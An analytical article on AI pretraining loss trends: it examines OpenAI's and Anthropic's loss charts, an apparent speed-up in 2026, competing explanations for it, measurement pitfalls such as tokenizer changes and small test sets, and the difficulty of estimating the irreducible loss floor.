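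The slow rate of 0.022 a year is less reliable than the fast one because it combines a drop in loss of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a drop of less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. Starting the first line at GPT-4 would make it flatter and the speed-up larger.

### Why this is not a learning curve

OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date. From one model to the next, OpenAI changed the amount and composition of the text, the network size, the computation and the training methods, so the chart can't be used to estimate the exponent. The loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and Astra. That would imply an exponent of −0.075 if OpenAI had trained Astra on ten times as much text and changed nothing else, or −0.037 with a hundred times as much. If the amount of text had stayed the same, the whole fall would be due to other changes. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training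 computation on the horizontal axis, which would help but would still mix the effects of better methods and more computation.

The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 does not count as a saturation region either, because the chart does not show whether the data increased. The loss on OpenAI's code set has since fallen by another 0.14 to 0.17, so pretraining had not reached a floor, at least on that set.

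Steady scaling would also have produced a different shape. If a developer starts from Chinchilla, quadruples the computation every year and splits the increase evenly between more parameters and more text, the 2022 formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.046 in the first year and by 0.038 in the second. The yearly gain keeps shrinking as the loss approaches E. The break of February 2026 is in the opposite direction, so something besides regular growth must have changed.

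### Explanations for the break

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require a sudden discovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used computing capacity it had built up but not yet used for pretraining. gw guesses that Spud and Astra are five or six months apart, which leaves time for one or more large training runs of three to four months. gw presents this explanation as the null hypothesis to beat, not as a certainty.

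Loss figures from a second laboratory, Anthropic, allow a rough check. Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic's models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of the two companies' curves are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes can be compared.

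机器之心 reports losses for Anthropic's models. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three successive Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, is at 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November are at 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

Dividing each yearly fall in loss by the period's average loss removes the units. The break is February 2026 for OpenAI and April 2026 for Anthropic, the date of Mythos Preview.

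| | Yearly fall before the break | Yearly fall since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, released models | 2.4% | 19% |
| Anthropic, ending with the unreleased November model | 7% | 18% |

These rates come from a few points and two different test sets, so only large differences between them are meaningful. OpenAI's rate before the break was about a third of Anthropic's, as one would expect if OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining. A laboratory that is catching up should improve unusually fast for a while. So far the figures favour gw's reading.

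They do not settle the question, because Anthropic's curve steepened too, and 机器之心 describes it as dropping sharply in 2026. Part of the 18% arises because the period starts at one model's release and ends with an unreleased model. Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its released ones, and the August model already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. If Mythos Preview also existed one to three months before its release, the last figure in the table drops to between 16% and 13%, still well above the earlier rate.

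Better methods could have sped up progress at both companies. McCandlish, now also at Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress so fast that total computation is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than its loss. If that is right, much of the recent fall in loss came from lowering the learning curve, and less from moving along an existing one.

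Better data can lower the curve too. Patel and Han took one training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination. With 10^19 operations per model, six years of better text were worth a 12-fold increase in computation and six years of better recipes a 3.7-fold increase, and the two gains were mostly independent. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different collections. Their largest runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the ratio may well be different for commercial models, which use far more computation.

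Some of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact. thezvi doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. A small set affects the level of the loss more than the differences between models, because every model is tested on the same questions. Ord's stronger objection is that recent models train on a larger share of code, so the loss would fall on a test of code but might not on a test of prose.

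Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is relevant to that objection. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of 19 openly available models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of code matters little. The correlations suggest that the models rank similarly on all three measures, but they are weaker evidence about how fast loss falls, because two losses can be almost perfectly correlated while one falls three times as fast as the other.

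Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the loss. Loss per token is loss per character multiplied by the average number of characters in a token, so longer tokens raise it even when the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it does not, it may hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the flat stretch would be a little less flat than it looks. The switch came almost two years before the break, so it cannot have caused the break.

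### Where the floor is

No experiment has measured E, the loss floor. Researchers estimate it by fitting a formula to losses well above the floor, which is why the same DeepMind runs gave 1.69 in one fit and 1.82 in a refit. The two estimates differ by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.16 by which Chinchilla's loss exceeds the floor in the refit.

E also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Source code is easier to predict than web pages because it is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases, so a loss of 0.73 on OpenAI's code does not mean that a model has gone below DeepMind's floor of 1.69. Even for two collections of Wikipedia articles, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted different floors, 3.9 and 3.2 nats. Losses must also be in the same units to be compared. At roughly four bytes per token, the refitted E of 1.82 nats per token is about 0.66 bits per byte, and Kimi-K2-Base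 has since reached 0.64 on other text. This could mean that the refitted floor is too high, or that the other text is easier to predict.

Context length also affects the loss floor. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which derives the power-law exponent from statistics of the language, the floor is the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains about the next token given unlimited preceding text. A model with limited context has a higher floor. More data would lower its loss only to that floor, and a longer context would let the loss fall further.

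Settings that have nothing to do with language can change the measured loss too. Kaplan lists several that would raise it without making the finished model worse, including the learning-rate decay at the end of training and test data in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable the model is, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z.

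Averaged over enough text, no model's loss can fall below the text's entropy, so the loss of any trained model is an upper bound on that floor, a fact Cagnetta and colleagues use. Apart from sampling error in a small test set, the floor for OpenAI's code is therefore at most 0.732, and each better model lowers that bound. Estimating the floor itself would require a learning curve, made by training models with one recipe on several amounts of text and scoring them all on the same held-out code. OpenAI's chart has no such series of models.
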